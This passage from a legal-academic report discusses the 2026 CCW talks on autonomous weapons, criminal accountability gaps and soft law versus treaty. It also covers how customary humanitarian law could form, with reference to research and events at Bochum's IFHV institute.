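At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for going beyond existing law. It accepted that people must control such weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also said the weapons could reduce the harm war causes.

This last point is the best argument on the sceptical side. A munition that recognises tanks more reliably than a tired gunner would spare civilians, and a treaty drafted too early might prohibit it. India added that the technology changes quickly and that rules should not obstruct or stigmatise legitimate research. The precision argument is weaker as a defence of leaving decisions entirely to each state, because a state can claim the benefits of precision without showing that its own weapon is precise.

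The United States took a different position from Russia's, praising the September report and asking for more time to clarify how existing rules apply, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This approach could produce useful detail, and states might speak more freely if nothing they said could bind them, but it would provide no standard for judging a state that chose to share nothing.

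Austria gave the best reason for a treaty, arguing that without common rules states will develop many national interpretations, which may undermine the law they all claim to follow. Two armies could release the same munition over the same kind of village, one with a live link and the other without, and each could say it had exercised enough control. The American list of unresolved issues supports Austria's argument, since it includes how humanitarian law applies to the use of these weapons and when a modified system needs a new review.

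Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argued for urgency. Armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, and states usually find it harder to agree on rules once they have invested in what those rules would restrict.

However, a treaty would bring clarity only if it settled the questions that the September report left out to reach consensus. Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as others did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China, India and the United States have not joined either ban. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, because the CCW includes states with very different military interests.

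Panama pointed to Article 8 of the CCW as another possibility, which Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had raised in a working paper. The article obliges the UN to convene a conference on a new protocol if a majority of the parties, 65 of 128, agree to it. Supporters of a binding ban may have that majority, but the CCW's practice is to adopt protocols by consensus. Article 8 could therefore lead to formal negotiations that Russia did not want, without producing a protocol.

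### Bochum and the talks

None of the working papers or side events listed on UNODA's page for the two 2026 sessions came from the institute. The papers came from Egypt, Türkiye, the ICRC, an organisation called Human Flag Association and the chair. The organisers of side events included the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR and Stop Killer Robots. The page covers only one year and does not name the members of delegations, so the institute may have contributed earlier or advised a government. No statement or paper by IFHV staff has been found for other years either, but a decade of meetings has produced too many documents to rule one out.

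A team from another German university, Halle, did attend the talks in March 2026, as ACGO's *Geneva* (2026) describes. The team collected states' positions with a questionnaire, observed the negotiations on the rolling text and met delegates from Germany, Austria and the United States. It was studying the negotiations themselves, which may interest political scientists more than lawyers.

Two members of the journal's advisory board, both from other institutions, spoke in Geneva. Robin Geiß, then at the University of Glasgow, discussed risk management and state responsibility at the informal meeting of April 2016. He treated autonomous weapons as a hazardous technology. Because nobody can foresee everything such weapons will do, he wanted states to spell out their duties to keep the risk low. He suggested considering liability without proof of fault for any harm that still occurred, as states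 already accept for damage that their space objects cause on the ground.

The farmer whose truck the munition destroyed through an unforeseeable fault would then have to show only that the weapon caused the damage. But war causes a great deal of lawful damage, for which states do not normally pay. A state would have to accept a stricter standard for an autonomous munition than for an artillery shell that hit the truck by accident. It might do so if it believed that the new weapon carried risks of a different kind, but governments disagree about whether it does. Geiß became director of UNIDIR in 2021. In 2026 UNIDIR presented delegates with a field manual that applies humanitarian law to realistic scenarios in the air, on land and at sea.

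Thilo Marauhn, a professor in Giessen, spoke about responsibility for violations at the first informal meeting in 2014. He later wrote a book chapter that links "meaningful human control" to the politics of international law. States can support the phrase without agreeing on what makes control meaningful, which makes it useful in diplomacy but hard for a court or a commander to apply.

By December 2025 the rolling text referred instead to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the title of a side event in September 2026 mentioned the "retreat from 'meaningful'". The ICRC still prefers the older phrase. In the title of its 18 November statement to the review conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it urges states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

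## Teaching, doctoral research and events on new military technology

The institute's most direct research on autonomous weapons is Lorenz Rubner's doctoral thesis, "International Criminal Accountability in the Deployment of Autonomous Weapons". Rubner, a German-American lawyer, became a doctoral candidate at the IFHV in 2019. The IFHV's *Ongoing PhD Research*, an older list of projects, gives his supervisors as Thielbörger and Marco Sassòli, a professor in Geneva. Rubner set out to examine the idea that such weapons create an "accountability gap", determine the gap's limits and ask whether closing it would require new rules.

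### Criminal liability for an autonomous attack

Criminal courts convict people for acts committed with a guilty mind. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, this normally means the accused intended the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. If a commander releases a loitering munition to destroy tanks and it hits a farmer's truck, the commander may not have intended this or known it would happen. Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a munition cannot commit a crime. The programmer, who may have finished the work years before the war, is an even less likely defendant.

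Part of this gap exists even without autonomous weapons, since a gunner who honestly mistakes the truck for a military vehicle is not a war criminal either. Autonomy widens the gap only where nobody is guilty of a mistake that someone would have been guilty of with an ordinary weapon.

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, has defended autonomous weapons, arguing that they lack the biases and emotions that lead soldiers astray. In a reply, *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo calls the comparison between humans and machines flawed. Bo also disputes the claim that mistakes in war, whether or not AI caused them, will always leave a gap in accountability.

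Whether a commander is liable depends largely on the standard of fault. If recklessness is enough, a commander who never asked what else could match the target profile is liable, and the gap shrinks to system faults that no reasonable check would have revealed. Lawyers still disagree about the standard. The West Point blog Articles of War opened a series on oversight and accountability in March 2026 with *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*.

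It is unclear whether Rubner finished the thesis. He is not among the eleven people in the IFHV's *Completed PhD Research*, nor in its later lists of ongoing projects. But ten other candidates from the older list are also missing from both, and the later lists omit at least one current candidate, so his absence proves little. According to his IFHV profile, *Lorenz Rubner*, he worked in commercial arbitration until September 2022 and then became an assistant legal adviser to NATO's airborne early warning force in Geilenkirchen. The profile lists no publications after July 2022 and does not include the thesis. Two of the listed publications concern military technology: a post on cyber war crimes under the Rome Statute, written with Lisa M. Cohen, and one on Germany's position on autonomous weapons.

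### Rubner's case for soft law

The second of these posts, *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020) on Völkerrechtsblog, starts from the German government's coalition agreement, which rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control. Every party in the Bundestag, the German parliament, agreed with this, but they disagreed about what counts as autonomous. At a parliamentary hearing, a researcher criticised the defence ministry's definition as too narrow. Rubner saw the same problem in Geneva, where every state condemned autonomous weapons under its own definition. Some of these definitions were unrealistic, and a state that condemns only weapons nobody intends to build gives up nothing by doing so.

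The larger dispute was over whether the rules should be legally binding. Germany wanted "soft law", which states agree on without being bound by it. The Greens and the Left Party wanted a binding ban, if necessary outside the CCW and without the main military powers. The Bundestag rejected three bills for such a ban in 2020.

Rubner took the government's side. He argued that states accept soft law more readily because they can depart from it if circumstances change, and that it need not stop research into potentially beneficial uses of autonomy. It can also prepare the way for a treaty, or its content can become customary law without one. Rubner did not think that making rules binding secures compliance, since states have broken arms control treaties and soft law has had good effects. He cared more about which states take part. The Convention on Cluster Munitions then had 110 parties, but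 the main producers and users had stayed out.

The first part of this argument has held up well, since the CCW states agreed on their November 2026 mandate only by leaving out the word "binding". The claim that soft law hardens over time has less support so far. The guiding principles that the Geneva group adopted in 2019 have led to more talks, but not yet to a binding rule.

### Other doctoral projects

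None of the other 20 projects on the older list concerns weapons. Those closest to technology dealt with the right to data protection, mining in outer space and migrants' access to mobile phones and the internet. The later lists, one for each research cluster, include no projects on military technology either. In the closest project, listed in the IFHV's *Ongoing PhD Projects in Research Cluster I*, Rouven Diekjobst asks whether the German constitution's protection of human dignity is compatible with the law of armed conflict.

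The conflict he describes is real. Germany's constitutional court struck down a statute that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane, because doing so would violate the dignity of the innocent passengers. Humanitarian law, by contrast, accepts civilian deaths in an attack that meets the rule of proportionality.

Diekjobst's question is relevant to the argument that autonomous weapons violate dignity because a machine treats its target as an object, though his summary does not mention such weapons. The German court similarly said that the state would have treated the passengers as objects of a rescue operation for others. If that reasoning applied fully in war, it would also rule out many attacks by human soldiers.

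### The law clinic and the degree courses

Students at the institute can work on practical legal questions in the Bochum International Humanitarian Law Clinic. Robert Heinsch set it up while holding a guest chair at the IFHV from April 2018 to February 2019, according to the University of Giessen's *Dr. Robert Heinsch*. Students of law and related fields work in teams of five to ten with students from two European master's programmes, one in humanitarian action and one in human rights. The IFHV's *Bochum International Humanitarian Law Clinic* lists one course from 14 April to 30 June 2025.

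The teams do research for outside partners such as the ICRC, national Red Cross societies, NGOs and government agencies. They may write expert opinions, help to prepare court cases, draft treaty language or support victims who seek reparations. The institute gives four examples of past projects:

- case studies for the ICRC's "IHL in Action" project
- a report on German practice and legal opinion on a possible "right to access", with questions about an international fact-finding commission
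- a report on the Bundestag's role in implementing humanitarian law
- a report on what the ICRC does in violence other than armed conflict

None of the listed projects is about autonomous weapons, drones or AI, though the institute does not present the list as complete. The second project's method is still relevant, because determining whether a customary rule on autonomous weapons exists would require collecting the same kinds of evidence for many countries.

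The IFHV's lecturer profile *Robin Ramsahye* lists humanitarian law, human rights and international criminal law among the subjects he teaches at the law faculty and in the humanitarian action master's. No separate course on weapons or military technology was found, but a lecturer could easily cover either under humanitarian law.

### The Knut Ipsen Lectures

The institute started a lecture series in memory of its founder in 2022. None of the four lectures that the IFHV lists up to spring 2024 has new weapons in its title. Sassòli, Rubner's second supervisor, spoke in October 2022 about humanitarian law in the war in Ukraine, and Heintschel von Heinegg spoke in January 2023 about the future of the law of peace and armed conflict.

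Gilles Carbonnier, vice-president of the ICRC, came closer to the subject in his lecture "New Challenges to Humanitarianism" on 21 May 2025. The IFHV's *Invitation to the Knut Ipsen Lecture on Adressing New Challenges to Humanitarianism* (2025) states that conflicts were already eroding the core principles of international humanitarian law, and that new technologies and methods of warfare put it under further strain. Carbonnier was to explain how legal and humanitarian diplomacy could help. No report of the lecture has turned up, so it is not known whether he discussed autonomous weapons or repeated the ICRC's call for a treaty on them.

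### How a customary rule could form

If states do not agree on a treaty, a binding rule on autonomous weapons could still arise through custom. Heinsch, the founder of the clinic, wrote about custom and new military technologies in the first chapter of *International Humanitarian Law and the Changing Technology of War*, edited by Saxon (2013). Later chapters on particular weapons include one by Boothby on unmanned targeting and one by David Akerson on the illegality of "offensive lethal autonomy".

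The chapter did not come from the Bochum institute. Heinsch has held his post at Leiden University since March 2009, according to the university's *Robert Heinsch*, so he was in Leiden when the book appeared. He came to Bochum five years later. From 2011 to 2014 he was also responsible for spreading knowledge of humanitarian law at the German Red Cross, according to ICCT's *Robert Heinsch*.

A customary rule needs general state practice and *opinio juris*, states' belief that the law requires what they do. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* case of 1969, the International Court of Justice said that this practice should be extensive and virtually uniform, including among states whose interests are specially affected.

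The general rules on attacks do not have to meet this test again for each new weapon. The same court applied humanitarian law to nuclear weapons in 1996, although many of that law's principles are older than those weapons. New practice matters for a more specific rule, such as one requiring every loitering munition to have a live link to an operator.

Such a rule would be hard to prove while few states have the weapon. A state that has never used an autonomous munition may think the law forbids it or may not own one, and only the first reason counts as legal conviction. The practice of states that do own them is difficult to observe, because a strike on a truck looks the same from the ground whether an operator or the software chose the target. The remaining evidence is mostly government statements, and in negotiations governments seldom separate what they think the law is from what they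 would like it to become.

Practice can also change expectations before anyone makes a legal claim. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that states shape norms, sometimes tacitly, by designing and using drones and weapons with autonomous functions. If armies routinely give an operator only a few seconds to approve a strike, people may come to regard this as normal human control. The practice would not be customary law without *opinio juris*, but diplomats who later tried to define human control would struggle to ask for much more than that.

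### The 2025 workshop on customary law

On 18 and 19 September 2025 the IFHV and a University of Cologne institute held a workshop in Bochum on the first twenty years of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary humanitarian law. The IFHV had contributed to the study, which identified 161 rules. Diekjobst organised the workshop, which drew more than 20 participants from over 10 countries, according to the RUB Research School's *Revisiting Customary International Humanitarian Law*. Heinsch chaired the first panel, and Jean-Marie Henckaerts, one of the study's authors, gave the keynote. A book is in preparation.

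Autonomous weapons were part of the reason for the workshop but had no panel of their own. In their introduction to the papers, *Revisiting Customary IHL* (2025), Diekjobst, Rosa-Lena Lauterbach and Paulina Rob cite the debate on a convention on these weapons as an example of the difficulty of regulating modern warfare by treaty. They think renewed discussion of customary law may help fill gaps in treaty law.

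Several of the papers suggest that this will be difficult. Ilya Ivanov argued that the ICRC's study had in effect created or changed some rules while claiming only to record them. Vincent Widdig, who also wrote Articles of War's *Getting it right?*, criticised the study's heavy reliance on military manuals and UN statements and wanted more evidence from actual operations. This weakens Rubner's argument for soft law, because he had used the study as his main example of non-binding texts that help to establish custom. If lawyers follow Widdig, they will give less weight to an agreed text from Geneva and more to conduct in the field, which outsiders cannot see in the case of autonomous weapons.

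Mina Radončić's proposal would suit autonomous weapons better. She wanted the ICRC to mark questions on which customary law is unsettled, partly so that states cannot exploit the ambiguity. Her example was whether a soldier captured while fighting against his own country is a prisoner of war. The dispute over when an autonomous attack begins looks like another such question.

### Whose practice counts

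Stanislau Lashkevich, a doctoral candidate at the IFHV since August 2024, asked at the workshop whether the practice of some states should carry more weight than that of others. The ICRC's study had played down the idea of "specially affected" states because every state has a legal interest in humanitarian law. The United States objected that this treats countries with little experience of combat the same as those whose forces fight regularly.

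Lashkevich seeks a middle position in the Bofax he wrote for the occasion. He would give extra weight to the views of states with "sustained, transparent operational exposure" to a rule's subject, but only if several of them agree. Great-power status alone would not earn a state this extra weight.

Lashkevich's main example is reprisals against civilians, unlawful attacks that a state carries out to make an enemy stop its own violations. Additional Protocol I prohibits them, and the ICRC's study treats the prohibition as customary law. But the United States claims a right to reprisals in extreme cases, and Britain made a reservation when it joined the protocol. The prohibition would count as custom if only the number of states mattered, but Lashkevich considers its customary status contested. He reaches a similar conclusion about an absolute ban on severe environmental damage.

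He insists that no single state gets a veto, but writes that if several such states openly disagree, there is "no veto, but no crystallization either". This comes close to giving a small group a veto.

Lashkevich does not discuss autonomous weapons, but under his method a state that kept its use of them secret would lose influence over the law, which seems right. The states that resisted binding rules in November 2026, among them the United States, Britain, Israel and Turkey, could probably prevent a customary ban if they said openly that existing law permits the weapons, but opposing a treaty does not amount to taking that legal position. All of them belong to the group that agreed on human judgement and control in September 2026, and that agreement is the most plausible starting point for a customary rule.

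The meaning of "exposure" also matters. In his environmental example, Lashkevich looks first at states able to cause great damage, an approach that would favour the makers and users of autonomous weapons over the countries where the weapons are used. Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, noted that the United States had used the doctrine to claim a privileged role for itself and other powerful states. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, sees it as a possible way to give countries of the Global South more say. The court's wording allows this, since it referred to states whose interests are affected and did not require them to have fought.
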